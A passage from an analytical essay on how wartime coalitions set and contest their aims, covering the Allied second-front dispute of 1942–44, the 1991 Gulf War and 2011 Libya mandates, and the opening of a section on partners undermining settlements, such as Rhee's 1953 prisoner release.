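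Molotov again asked for a landing that would draw off 40 German divisions. With that help, he argued, the Soviet Union could either beat Hitler in 1942 or make his eventual defeat certain. If the answer was no, the Soviets would fight on alone as best they could, but the Red Army might not hold, and Hitler would then have the grain of Ukraine and the oil of the Caucasus. If the Americans waited, Molotov said, they would eventually have to bear the brunt of the war against a stronger Germany.

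Roosevelt asked his army chief, General George Marshall, whether they could tell Stalin that they were preparing a second front. Marshall said yes. Roosevelt then authorised Molotov to tell Stalin that the United States expected the formation of a second front that year. Marshall had agreed only to say that they were preparing a front, not that they expected one within seven months.

The public statement made the difference harder to see. In a press release of 11 June, the White House (1942) announced that the two sides had reached "full understanding" on "the urgent tasks of creating a second front in Europe in 1942". Molotov had written the text. According to a memorandum by Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, Marshall found the sentence too strong and wanted no mention of 1942, but Roosevelt insisted on keeping it. Molotov (1942) repeated the phrase in a telegram thanking the president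 for his hospitality.

When Molotov passed through London again, Churchill protected himself by giving him a paper, dated 10 June, which said the British could "give no promise" of a landing that year. The Soviet government thus had a public statement that implied a landing in 1942 and a private British paper that declined to guarantee one, so either side could later accuse the other of bad faith without lying.

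### North Africa instead of France

In July, Churchill suspended the next supply convoy to northern Russia after German aircraft and submarines had destroyed most of the previous one. Stalin replied on 23 July. He took Churchill's message to mean that Britain was refusing to send supplies by the northern route and was also putting off the second front until 1943, and he said his government could not tolerate that delay. He conceded that convoys involved losses, but argued that every major task in war did, and that Soviet losses were far greater.

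Churchill flew to Moscow in August 1942 to explain that there would be no landing in France that year. In his memorandum of 13 August, included in the Stalin and Churchill correspondence, Stalin treated the June communiqué as a decision that Britain had gone back on. He wrote that the Soviet command had counted on a second front when it planned its summer and autumn operations. He added that conditions were unusually good in 1942 because nearly all of Germany's best troops were in the east, and that conditions might not be as good in 1943.

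Churchill replied that nobody had broken a promise and quoted his paper of 10 June. He argued that the best second front available in 1942 was Torch, the planned invasion of French North Africa. Landing six or eight divisions on the Cherbourg peninsula, he said, would end in disaster without drawing any German divisions back from Russia, and would use up men and landing craft needed for a real invasion in 1943. Averell Harriman, Roosevelt's representative at the talks, supported him.

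Churchill was right about his own paper, and the communiqué did not strictly promise a landing. But he also said that talk of invading France had misled the enemy and held German forces on the Channel coast, so the statement Stalin had relied on was also useful to the British as a bluff. It is uncertain how far the Soviet generals counted on it. Stalin had good reason to exaggerate, and by 13 August the Soviets had the British warning in their files.

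The Americans and British landed in North Africa in November 1942. At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to assure Moscow that they would not make a deal with Germany. He and Churchill also gave Stalin a new date for crossing the Channel. By Stalin's account, they told him in February that they were preparing to cross in August 1943, or in September if weather or other causes interfered.

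They then postponed the invasion again. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* includes a resolution dated 20 May 1943, in which the American and British military chiefs set a target date of 1 May 1944. In early June, Stalin learned of the change. On 11 June he wrote to Roosevelt that the Soviet army would now have to do the job "almost single-handed". He complained that the Allies had decided this without Soviet participation, and said his government could not align itself with the decision.

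Churchill answered a week later that it would not help the Soviet Union if Britain threw away 100,000 men in a hopeless attack. German forces in France were still stronger than any he could land there in 1943. He thought he could help more by defeating Italy, and he offered to go anywhere for a meeting of the three leaders.

### The decision at Tehran

By the time of the meeting in November 1943, the Soviet Union was no longer close to defeat. Its armies were advancing, although Stalin said they still faced 210 German divisions and 50 more from Germany's allies. The invasion of France now had a code name, Overlord, and an initial force of 35 British and American divisions.

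Roosevelt opened by giving 1 May 1944 as the date for Overlord. But he and Churchill also asked what the forces in the Mediterranean should do until then, and some of the options would delay Overlord by one to three months. They wanted Stalin's opinion before deciding. Roosevelt said he personally opposed a delay.

Stalin wanted all operations in 1944 to support Overlord. He suggested landing in southern France about two months before it to pull German troops away from the north, even if that meant postponing the capture of Rome. Churchill agreed that the Allies should not scatter their forces, but he wanted some flexibility about the date. He was reluctant to leave some 20 British-controlled divisions idle in the eastern Mediterranean to avoid a delay he considered insignificant.

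The Soviet summary of the conference is harsher. According to the draft that the People's Commissariat on Foreign Affairs (1943) prepared and Stalin corrected, Roosevelt and Churchill initially refused to specify a starting date. The American record shows Roosevelt naming one within minutes. The accounts differ less than they appear to, because Roosevelt's date might slip by three months, and the Soviet government, which had already seen two dates pass, hardly counted that as specifying one.

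The American and British chiefs had chosen the target date for Overlord six months before the Tehran conference, so EBSCO's reference article *Teheran Conference* (2022) is slightly misleading when it says that the Allies decided there to carry out the invasion. At Tehran, the leaders gave up the option of delaying it for the sake of the Mediterranean. They agreed on May 1944, with a supporting landing in southern France. Stalin promised an offensive at about the same time, so that Germany could not move troops from east to west. He had also said that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan once Germany was beaten, so each side could still withhold something the other wanted.

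The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and the main Soviet offensive began later that month.

### What the date and place of the landing decided

All three governments wanted to defeat Germany completely, and none of them signed a separate peace. They still disagreed for three years about when to land in France, because the date affected whose soldiers would die. Each month without a front in France left the Red Army facing most of the German army. An early landing would have shifted some of the losses to the British, and Molotov admitted in Washington that they would have to bear the brunt of it. Churchill told the conference at Tehran that Britain, with a population of 46 million, could send no divisions to Europe beyond the 16 it had set aside for Overlord. All further reinforcements would have to come from the United States.

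Both sides also argued that their preferred date would save lives overall. Stalin said a quick landing would shorten the war, and Churchill said a premature one would fail and lengthen it. Churchill's military case was strong in 1942, when the Allies were short of landing craft and had only a few divisions to put ashore. His case for 1943 is harder to judge, because the forces that might have invaded France had gone to the Mediterranean, partly at British urging. Churchill wanted his troops in action during the first half of 1944 partly so that nobody could accuse Britain and America of letting the Soviet Union bear the brunt of the war.

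A government can keep a pledge not to make a separate peace while leaving most of the fighting to its partner. The partner's main remedy is to leave the war, which it has also pledged not to do. Stalin therefore benefited from his allies' fear of a separate peace, even though he never threatened one. Because of this fear, Roosevelt may have kept the date in the 1942 communiqué to encourage an ally he could not do without.

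The Soviet Union stayed in the war against Germany for almost four years, although it had seemed likely to leave. It suffered huge losses in the first two years, its partners repeatedly disappointed it, and it fought on a separate front, which alone would make it a likely defector on Weisiger's argument. The pledge may have helped, but Germany also had little to offer. Hitler was fighting to destroy the Soviet state and take its land, and he had already broken one pact with Stalin, so any terms would have been hard to believe. Historians still argue about whether reported contacts between Soviet and German agents in Stockholm in 1943 were serious. After the summer of that year, the Soviet Union was winning and could expect more from victory than from any deal.

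The landing site also mattered for the peace, because each army would have the most influence over the countries it occupied. According to EBSCO, Stalin sought territory in eastern Europe, and Churchill tried to prevent Soviet dominance there. A western army in the Balkans might have reached some of those countries before the Red Army, while an army in France would have had to cross Germany first.

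Stalin's position on the Balkans changed. In September 1941 he had asked for a landing there or in France. At Tehran he argued that the Balkans were far from the heart of Germany and that northern France was the best place to attack. He may have wanted to keep western troops out of a region that his armies would soon enter. But his military needs had also changed, because in 1941 he needed a diversion anywhere that would pull German divisions away, and by late 1943 he wanted the shortest way to finish the war.

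Bohlen's minutes of the first session don't support the claim, sometimes made, that Churchill planned to get into the Balkans ahead of the Red Army. Churchill said there was no plan to send a large army to the region, only commandos and small expeditions to help the Yugoslav partisans. It was Roosevelt who suggested landing at the head of the Adriatic and pushing north-east into Romania to meet the Soviet advance. Churchill was also the leader most willing to delay Overlord, although a later landing in France gave the Red Army more time to move west. Accepting a delay made little sense if he was already thinking mainly about where the armies would meet, unless he expected the Mediterranean campaign to achieve more than he told Stalin.

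When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Soviet troops held Warsaw, Bucharest, Budapest, Vienna and Berlin. American and British troops held western Germany and most of Italy.

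## Agreeing on a narrow common aim: the Gulf in 1991 and Libya in 2011

Partners who cannot agree on a full end state can still fight together if they write down only the aims they all accept and leave the rest vague. The coalitions that fought Iraq in 1991 and Libya's government in 2011 agreed on much narrower aims than the complete victory set out in the Allies' declaration of 1942.

In the river valley, the two allies could announce that they are fighting to reopen the lower road and restore security in the valley. The distant ally could promise its voters the troops will come home once the road is open. The state that lost its towns could tell its people that the valley will never be secure while the enemy holds them. Both statements fit the announcement, so the allies can start fighting together at once.

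A vague statement of the coalition's aim attracts members that would refuse a larger one, along with the bases and legal authority they can provide. It also postpones the partners' disagreement until the agreed minimum is within reach. Until then, whoever commands most of the force largely decides what the vague words mean in practice. By the time the disagreement surfaces, the distant ally has what it came for and is harder for its partner to persuade to continue.

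### What the Security Council authorised in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council passed Resolution 660 the same day, demanding that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to the positions it had held on 1 August. Sanctions followed, and on 29 November the Council authorised war in *Resolution 678* (1990), which passed by 12 votes to 2, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining.

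Iraq had until 15 January 1991 to comply. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce Resolution 660 and the later resolutions on the crisis, and to "restore international peace and security in the area". The phrase "all necessary means" was a compromise between James Baker, the US secretary of state, who had wanted the Council to authorise force explicitly, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, who preferred a milder phrase.

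Anyone could check whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, but there was no similar test for whether peace and security had returned to the area. One government could hold that peace would return as soon as the invasion ended, and another that it could not return while Iraq kept a huge army and chemical weapons.

The Council also named no commander, ruled out no type of operation and set no end date for the authority. It asked only that the states involved keep it informed. Any member that later thought the war had gone too far would have needed a new resolution to stop it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that resolution.

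### Washington's longer list

On the day the deadline expired, President George H. W. Bush signed *National Security Directive 54* (1991), which stayed secret until 1997. He authorised military action for four purposes: to get all Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, to restore Kuwait's legitimate government, to protect American citizens abroad, and to "promote the security and the stability of the Persian Gulf".

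To achieve these purposes, US and coalition forces were to destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and its command system. They were also to eliminate the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, as an effective fighting force, and to weaken Iraqis' support for their government. None of these objectives appears in Resolution 678. According to Stieb's *A Hope, Not a Policy* (2021), a history based on the administration's papers, Bush's officials used the Council's phrase about restoring peace and security as the legal basis for the wider aims.

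Bush kept the decision to stop for himself. Operations would end "only when I have determined" that the four purposes had been met. He could tell from events whether the two purposes concerning Kuwait had been met, but whether the Gulf was stable was a matter of judgement. He could therefore justify stopping on the day Kuwait was freed or some time later.

Under the directive, replacing Iraq's leadership would also become "an explicit objective" of the United States if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition's members or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Otherwise, removing Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was not an aim of the war.

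Stieb explains the longer list using the historians Freedman and Karsh's distinction between the problem of Kuwait and the problem of Saddam. If Iraq left Kuwait peacefully, it would satisfy the Council and keep its army and weapons programmes. Richard Haass, the Middle East director on Bush's National Security Council staff, had pointed this out in August 1990. He thought a punishing war would make Iraq much easier to contain. Officials in Washington therefore had reasons to prefer war to the outcome the coalition publicly demanded. They expected partners to complain that they were "moving the goalposts", and they avoided discussing the wider aims openly.

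### How far each partner would go

On 27 January, ten days into the air war, Egypt's deputy foreign minister, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told reporters that Egypt supported only the liberation of Kuwait, not a change of government in Iraq or the destruction of its army. The Los Angeles Times' *Egyptian Reminder to U.S.--Support Ends at Iraqi Border* (1991) adds that some senior Egyptians privately hoped for Saddam's fall and the end of Iraq's unconventional weapons, but wanted its army left more or less intact as a counterweight to Iran. In public they would take no position that lacked UN cover, because Arabs were watching the bombing of Iraq on television every night. A diplomat told the newspaper that the Arab partners would hold together as long as people saw the war as defending one Arab country, not as attacking another.

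Syria sent about 20,000 soldiers to the Gulf and Egypt sent 38,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition Arabs OK Plan for Gulf Security*. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare reports that both governments joined the ground offensive on condition that their troops would not fight inside Iraq.

Saudi Arabia had the most leverage, because the coalition could not have fought a ground war without its territory. Its rulers took only five days to invite American troops in, even though doing so hurt them politically at home. Stieb finds that the Saudis, the Kuwaitis and other allies in the region preferred a weakened government run by Sunni Muslims, even under Saddam, to an Iraq dominated by its Shia majority, which might side with Iran. They would have welcomed a general who overthrew Saddam and kept the country together.

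Turkey closed the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory and let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its Incirlik air base, but it kept its army out of the fighting. Bush's directive called for the United States to encourage Turkey and Syria only to put more troops on their borders with Iraq, which would draw Iraqi forces away from Kuwait.

The French government was divided over where its forces should fight. On the first day of the air war, its defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, announced that the 12,000 French troops in Saudi Arabia would fight only in Kuwait. *Defense Chief One of France's Top Doves* (1991), from the Los Angeles Times, reports that President François Mitterrand contradicted him on television three days later. Mitterrand said French aircraft were free to fly over Iraq and suggested that French ground troops would probably go there too. Chevènement resigned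 on 29 January, complaining in a letter quoted in *French Defense Official Resigns* (1991) that the war was moving further every day from the UN's objectives. In February, a French division drove into Iraq on the coalition's western flank.

A member of Parliament asked the British prime minister, John Major, for a full list of the allies' military objectives. Major replied in one sentence that the government's objectives were those of the Security Council's resolutions (Hansard, 1991). He could truthfully say this without mentioning the Republican Guard.

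Most of these limits were geographical, which made them fairly easy to respect. The plan for the ground war sent American, British and French divisions through the desert in Iraq to outflank the Iraqi army in Kuwait, while the Egyptians and Syrians advanced into Kuwait. A partner that refused to fight in Iraq could therefore stay in the coalition without stopping the others from fighting there.

Israel was the one country the United States wanted to keep out of the war. Iraq began firing missiles at Israeli cities on the second night. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to split the coalition by provoking Israel to respond, since Arab governments would have found it very hard to fight beside Israel. Bush had foreseen this, and his directive committed the United States to discouraging Israel from taking part even if Iraq attacked it, and to answering such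 an attack with American force. The US government sent Patriot missile batteries and used many aircraft to hunt for Iraqi launchers in the western desert. Israel stayed out, and no Arab partner left the coalition.

### The Soviet plan of February 1991

In the last days before the ground offensive, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly brokered a peace that would have met the coalition's public demand but let Iraq's army survive. The Soviet Union had voted for Resolution 678 but sent no troops. According to the Washington Institute's *Gorbachev's Choice*, he wanted Iraq out of Kuwait to protect his relations with the United States, and he wanted to spare Saddam humiliation to placate hardliners at home.

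Gorbachev and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, first agreed on eight points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Day in the Gulf*, and then revised them into a six-point plan. According to the translated Soviet notes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Tariq Aziz* (1991), Aziz wanted the Council to cancel all its later resolutions as soon as a ceasefire began. Gorbachev told him that the Americans would treat this as a precondition and use it as a pretext to attack. When Gorbachev asked whether Iraq could leave Kuwait in a week or ten days, Aziz said that was impossible with 500,000 soldiers there.

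Under the six points, Iraq would start to withdraw the day after a ceasefire and finish within three weeks, though it had originally asked for three or four months. It would release its prisoners within three days, and UN observers or peacekeepers would supervise. The Council's resolutions would lapse once the last Iraqi soldier had left.

The United States answered for the coalition on 22 February. It would not start a ground campaign if Iraq began a large-scale withdrawal by noon the next day, left Kuwait City within 48 hours and finished withdrawing within a week. It argued that Iraq had occupied Kuwait within hours, so a withdrawal that took longer than a week would not be the immediate one that Security Council Resolution 660 required (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). It also rejected an early end to sanctions because Saddam could use the oil money to rearm.

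Weisiger points out that to meet the shorter deadline and leave in a week, Iraq would have had to abandon almost all of its army's heavy equipment. In his account, Bush had by now raised his aims to include substantially weakening that army, and an Iraqi offer that would have guaranteed peace before the war was no longer enough. Egypt had publicly rejected that aim, but the deadline let the United States pursue it by insisting on a strict reading of a word that Egypt and every other partner had accepted.

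On 23 February, Gorbachev telephoned one leader after another to ask for a Security Council meeting to merge the two plans. The National Security Archive notes record their replies. Major said it was too late to discuss anything except the coalition's terms. Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian president, didn't believe Aziz and thought Iraq was stalling. Mitterrand insisted on seven days and said France had obligations to the coalition and could not act alone. Hafez al-Assad, the Syrian president, praised the Soviet effort and wished it success, but promised nothing.

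Giulio Andreotti, Italy's prime minister, was the most sympathetic. He thought the remaining differences were small. He said many people feared that Saddam would keep his army of half a million, but they could discuss that later, in line with the UN plan. He offered to try to influence Bush.

These are Soviet notes of polite conversations, so they may make the partners sound friendlier to the plan than they were. Even so, none of the coalition's leaders offered to break with the United States over whether the timetable should be 7 days or 21. Saddam's reputation helped Washington, because leaders who expected him to cheat had little interest in a longer timetable. The ground offensive began on 24 February, and Bush halted it after 100 hours, with Kuwait free and Saddam still in power.

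### Why the coalition did not go to Baghdad

Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, gave their reasons in their 1998 memoir, *A World Transformed*. In a passage that Snopes reproduces, they wrote that if they had tried to remove Saddam by occupying Iraq, "the coalition would instantly have collapsed", with the Arabs deserting it in anger and other allies pulling out. They also gave reasons unrelated to their partners: American troops would probably not have found Saddam, they would have had to govern Iraq with no way out in sight, and the invasion would have ruined the precedent of acting within a UN mandate.

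On one reading, the partners' limits constrained Washington. Egypt had announced its limit in January, and Saudi Arabia could have closed the bases and roads that an army marching on Baghdad would have needed. Weisiger gives two main reasons for stopping, the risk that the coalition would collapse and the danger of guerrilla warfare in Iraqi cities. The limits could also have constrained Washington without any partner repeating them, because officials who expected the coalition to fall apart had little reason to plan for Baghdad.

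The other reading is that Washington wanted to stop anyway and used its partners as a convenient reason. Stieb supplies most of the evidence for this. Bush's team decided early in the crisis not to pursue regime change directly, and its senior members recalled no serious disagreement about that. They feared that Iraq would break up without a strongman and that Iran would benefit, and they doubted that Saddam's successor would be much better. They also expected his own generals to overthrow him after such a defeat, so that the United States would not have to. Little evidence supported this expectation, and in January the CIA had reported that the regime seemed fully in control.

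The burning of Kuwait's oil wells is a partial test of whether Bush was looking for a reason to go further. The *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), issued on 23 February and included in the Public Papers of the Presidents, accused Iraq of a scorched-earth policy and of setting fire to oil facilities. A US Navy chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a collection of declassified Gulf War records, lists about 140 of Kuwait's 950 wells as burning around that time. Bush had secretly decided in January that if Iraq destroyed the oil fields, replacing its leadership would become an explicit aim. The fires gave him a reason to go further that he had already approved, but he didn't use it.

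Washington was also willing to override its partners when it cared enough. Egypt did not want the Iraqi army destroyed, but American aircraft destroyed as much of it as they could reach. The comparison with a march on Baghdad is imperfect, because only the attack on an army in and around Kuwait could pass for liberating Kuwait.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Bush would have stopped in roughly the same place even if every partner had agreed to go on. The partners' limits were real, but he seldom pushed against them. Those limits probably affected what he said in public and how hard he worked to keep Israel out of the war more than where he stopped.

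Criticism of the decision grew once Saddam had survived. In 1994, Paul Keating, Australia's prime minister, said it was a great pity that "we never went after Saddam Hussein in the first place", as quoted in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Brent Scowcroft*. A critic in The New York Review of Books found the claims in Bush and Scowcroft's memoir triumphalist and their legacy more troublesome than they acknowledged. By then they were defending a disputed decision, so they had a reason to stress the constraints on it. But few people had proposed taking Baghdad at the time. Stieb finds that, of the major American outlets, only the Wall Street Journal's editorial board called for it. Most other advocates of regime change did not explain how they would achieve it.

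The narrow aim left the coalition with no agreed policy for Iraq after Kuwait was free. Saddam crushed uprisings by Shia and Kurdish Iraqis in March 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 687* (1991), which kept sanctions in force and required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear programme. American planners got their further aims into a UN text, but only after the victory.

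The partners had not agreed on who would protect the Gulf either. In March, Egypt and Syria offered their troops as the core of an Arab force and wanted Western soldiers to leave early. By July that plan was failing. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Mubarak had withdrawn most of his troops, apparently angry that Western firms were winning the contracts to rebuild Kuwait. Syria pulled out most of its troops too, and Kuwaiti officials preferred to rely on American and British ships and aircraft.

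### A mandate to protect civilians

Twenty years later, another coalition went to war with a more limited mandate and ended up overthrowing a government. Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi in February 2011. By mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he promised on the radio to show no mercy to anyone there who resisted. The Arab League had already asked the Security Council for a no-fly zone.

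On 17 March, the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It demanded a ceasefire and banned flights over Libya. It also authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to "protect civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form" on Libyan territory. The resolution did not mention removing Qaddafi. It supported the efforts of a UN envoy and the African Union to find a political solution.

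The ban on an occupation force won over governments that feared another Iraq. It did not clearly exclude smaller numbers of soldiers, and in April, Britain, France and Italy announced that they were sending military advisers to the rebels. In June, France admitted that it had dropped weapons to rebels in the mountains south-west of Tripoli. In February, the UN had banned arms deliveries to Libya, but the new resolution authorised measures to protect civilians "notwithstanding" that embargo. The French government argued that this covered its weapons, but Russia called the deliveries a violation.

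The authority to protect people under threat could be interpreted even more broadly. A threat lasts as long as someone is able and willing to attack, so a government could consider the task finished when a particular column of tanks turned back, or only when the man who had sent it was gone.

The bombing began on 19 March and quickly stopped the advance on Benghazi. The next day Amr Moussa, the Arab League's secretary general, complained that the bombing went beyond the no-fly zone the League had requested. President Barack Obama defended the narrow aim in a speech on 28 March. He said he wanted Qaddafi out of power, but that if the United States tried to overthrow him by force, "our coalition would splinter". Bush and Scowcroft had given the same reason for stopping short of Baghdad.

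### How NATO members stayed out of the strikes

NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March. Its Council decides by consensus, so any of its 28 members could have blocked the move. Several members disliked the war. Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had asked in February what business NATO had in Libya. Germany had abstained in the UN Security Council vote and withdrawn its ships from NATO operations in the Mediterranean. Neither country blocked the decision. NATO command benefited Turkey by giving it a say in a war that France, Britain and the United States were already fighting without it.

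NATO members could let the Libya operation go ahead because agreeing to it did not oblige them to fight. Eight of them bombed targets on the ground: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. The Netherlands and Spain sent fighter aircraft to help enforce the no-fly zone, and Turkey sent ships to enforce the arms embargo. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, complained in June that although every ally had voted for the mission, fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third had been willing to join the strikes. He added that many of the absent allies lacked the equipment.

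Countries that did send bombers each had a representative at the air operations centre, known as a red card holder, who could refuse a target if attacking it would break that country's own rules. The commander would then look for another country's aircraft to hit it, so a refusal protected a government from responsibility for a particular strike but didn't stop it.

In the Kosovo war of 1999, some governments could block their allies' strikes as well as refuse to take part themselves. The larger allies reviewed sensitive targets in advance and vetoed some of them. President Jacques Chirac of France later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Such a veto lets a reluctant partner keep the whole campaign within limits, but it causes delays that infuriate the commander. A red card disrupts the other partners less because it withholds only one country's forces.

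The Libyan campaign was easier to start because coalition members could stay out of the bombing. But members that had doubts and kept their aircraft out had less influence over the bombing's aims, and the most enthusiastic members did most of the fighting.

### Two definitions of the end in one week

NATO's foreign ministers met in Berlin on 14 April and, together with the other states taking part, set three conditions for ending the operation. Attacks and threats of attack against civilians had to end. Qaddafi's government had to verifiably withdraw its forces, including snipers and mercenaries, to their bases and out of every town they had entered or besieged. It also had to let humanitarian aid reach everyone in Libya who needed it. The ministers endorsed a call from a wider group of governments for Qaddafi to leave power, but did not make his departure a condition.

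On 15 April, several newspapers carried a joint article by Obama, British prime minister David Cameron and French president Nicolas Sarkozy. They accepted that the UN mandate was to protect civilians and not to remove Qaddafi by force, but wrote that it was "impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power". They argued that the cities that had resisted him would face a fearful vengeance if the world let him stay, so NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he ruled.

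Qaddafi could in principle have ended the bombing under the ministers' conditions by pulling back his troops and letting in aid, but under the leaders' article he could end it only by giving up power. He had little reason to meet the ministers' conditions if he believed the leaders, who governed the three most powerful members of the coalition.

### Rival ways out

Other governments proposed endings that would have left Qaddafi's future open, at least for a while. On 7 April, Erdoğan put forward a plan under which Qaddafi's forces would withdraw from besieged cities, aid would go in and Libyans would begin a transition to democracy. Three days later, African Union leaders including Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president, took a similar plan to Tripoli. It called for an immediate ceasefire and then talks about a transition. Qaddafi accepted it, but the rebels' council in Benghazi rejected it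 the next day because it did not require him to go.

The African plan had two weaknesses. Qaddafi had already declared one ceasefire, on 18 March, and kept fighting, and his troops were still shelling the rebel city of Misrata when he accepted the African proposal. The rebels had an air force fighting on their side and could hope for more than a compromise. Within a month Turkey gave up on a settlement that included Qaddafi, and on 3 May Erdoğan told him to step down.

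On 22 June, Italy's foreign minister, Franco Frattini, called for an immediate suspension of hostilities so that aid could get through. Three days earlier, NATO had admitted that one of its bombs had probably killed civilians in Tripoli. France, Britain and NATO's secretary general all refused, arguing that Qaddafi would use a pause to regroup. Italy had the power to block the operation's next renewal, because NATO approved it for 90 days at a time and every member had to agree. But Italy had supported a renewal on 1 June, and it continued to provide bases and aircraft.

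France then loosened its terms. On 10 July, its defence minister, Gérard Longuet, suggested that the bombing could stop once Libyans were talking to one another and soldiers on both sides had returned to barracks. He said Qaddafi would be in another room of his palace with another title. Ten days later, the foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that Qaddafi might stay in Libya if he clearly left political life. Britain soon accepted this, though it preferred that he leave the country.

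The French formula dropped any demand for exile but still required Qaddafi to give up power. By July the war had lasted longer than its supporters expected, and France may have wanted a way out before the autumn. The offer produced no settlement, and the rebels entered Tripoli in August. On 20 October, NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving Qaddafi's home town of Sirte, and rebels caught him nearby and killed him. NATO ended its operation on 31 October.

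### Had the campaign outgrown its mandate?

In September 2016, the British House of Commons' Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that if the coalition's main purpose in Libya had been to protect civilians in Benghazi, it had achieved this in less than 24 hours. By the summer of 2011, the committee said, the limited intervention "had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change". It thought Britain should have urged its allies to pause once Benghazi was safe and use political contacts with the regime. It also found that the government had failed to recognise that the threat to civilians was overstated. Part of its evidence was that Qaddafi's forces had earlier retaken other towns without attacking civilians there.

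The British government replied that Qaddafi was unpredictable and had both the means and the motive to carry out his threats. The three leaders argued more fully in their article that a ruler who has turned his army on his own cities can do so again as soon as the aircraft leave, so civilians could not be safe while he was in power. Reiter describes this fear that an enemy will break a settlement.

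The committee's figure of 24 hours applies only to Benghazi. The mandate covered civilians throughout Libya, and Qaddafi's troops besieged Misrata until the middle of May. The coalition therefore had reason to continue for at least two months after the committee would have paused. But the siege does not show that protecting the people of Misrata required removing Qaddafi. The coalition never found out whether he would have met the ministers' three conditions, because its leading members announced at about the time the conditions were set that meeting them would not be enough.

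The government's position is hardest to defend for the autumn. After Tripoli fell, Qaddafi's remaining forces held a few towns, and NATO continued to bomb them in Sirte while the rebels besieged the city with civilians still inside. A government that had abstained in March because it trusted the wording about civilians had good reason to feel misled, though one can argue that Qaddafi's forces still threatened people nearby. Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria on 4 October 2011, and the Russian ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya.

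### Which texts could be checked

The two coalitions relied on texts that differed in how easily anyone could tell whether their aims had been met.

| Text | What would show that the aim was met | What partners could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 678, on Kuwait | Iraqi troops back at their positions of 1 August 1990 | How quickly they had to leave |
| Resolution 678, on peace and security | Nothing specific | How weak Iraq had to be, and for how long |
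| Resolution 1973, on civilians | Nothing specific | Who was under threat, and what would end the threat |
| NATO's three conditions | No attacks, troops in their bases, aid getting through | Whether a threat of attack remained |
| The three leaders' article | Qaddafi out of power | Whether the Security Council had authorised it |

The demand that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait helped limit the 1991 war because all the partners could see when Iraq had met it. This also made the Soviet plan dangerous for Washington, since an enemy that knows exactly what it must concede can offer that and no more. The United States had to argue about the speed of the withdrawal because it could dispute almost nothing else in the agreed text.

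Libya had no equivalent line. The Council had authorised the protection of civilians, but no observation could prove that this was complete. Qaddafi's departure, which was easy to verify, was not an authorised aim. A planner told to carry out Resolution 1973 would have had to choose between stopping when the tanks left Benghazi and continuing until Qaddafi fell, and either choice would have favoured some partners over others. NATO's three conditions would have given it much more to measure.

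Resolution 678 also authorized force to restore peace and security in the area, a vaguer aim than freeing Kuwait. In March 2003, twelve years after Kuwait was freed, the American and British governments cited that authority, together with Iraq's failure to disarm as Resolution 687 required, as part of their legal case for invading Iraq. Many of the governments that had supported Resolution 678 in 1990, including France and Russia, rejected that reading.

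## How a partner can block or undo a settlement

A partner that wants to keep fighting can do more damage to a peace than one that withdraws its troops, because the enemy has little reason to stop shooting while someone in the coalition is still shooting at it.

Suppose the distant ally and the enemy in the river valley agree on a border just below the lost towns. The state that lost them can refuse to sign. It can shell the enemy to provoke return fire that also hits its ally's camp. Its soldiers can keep holding a bridge that the treaty gives to the enemy, and they can free any prisoners they guard who are covered by the treaty. The state can also bypass the ally's government and appeal to its voters or legislature, as Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, did in March 2015 when he spoke to the US Congress against the nuclear agreement that President Obama was negotiating with Iran.

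Refusing to sign is often the weakest of these moves, because a ceasefire can work without a government's approval as long as its army stops fighting.

The other partners can offer the objector money, weapons or a guarantee against a later attack, or threaten to settle without the objector. A guarantee helps only to the extent that the objector trusts it. The threat works if the objector would do worse alone than under the settlement and the enemy would keep to a settlement that the objector rejects. Stephen Stedman, who studied peace processes in civil wars, called this threat the "departing train" strategy.

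A shared planner would therefore have to estimate which settlements each government could block or undo, as well as which it would accept. An ending that most partners want is not really an option if one of them can make the enemy reject it.

### Rhee opens the prison camps

The two sides in the Korean War negotiated for two years while they fought over much the same ground. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, wanted a reunified Korea and the Chinese army out of it, and the armistice would give him neither. His troops fought in the UN Command, the American-led coalition under General Mark Clark, and by 1953 they held about two-thirds of its front.

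The last big dispute was over prisoners who did not want to go home. On 8 June 1953 the negotiators agreed to put them in the care of a commission of neutral states and let their own governments try to change their minds. Staff officers at Panmunjom, the village where the two sides met, then reached complete agreement on the text. Soon afterwards, between midnight and dawn on 18 June, some 25,000 North Korean prisoners walked out of four camps in the south, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Most disappeared into the population.

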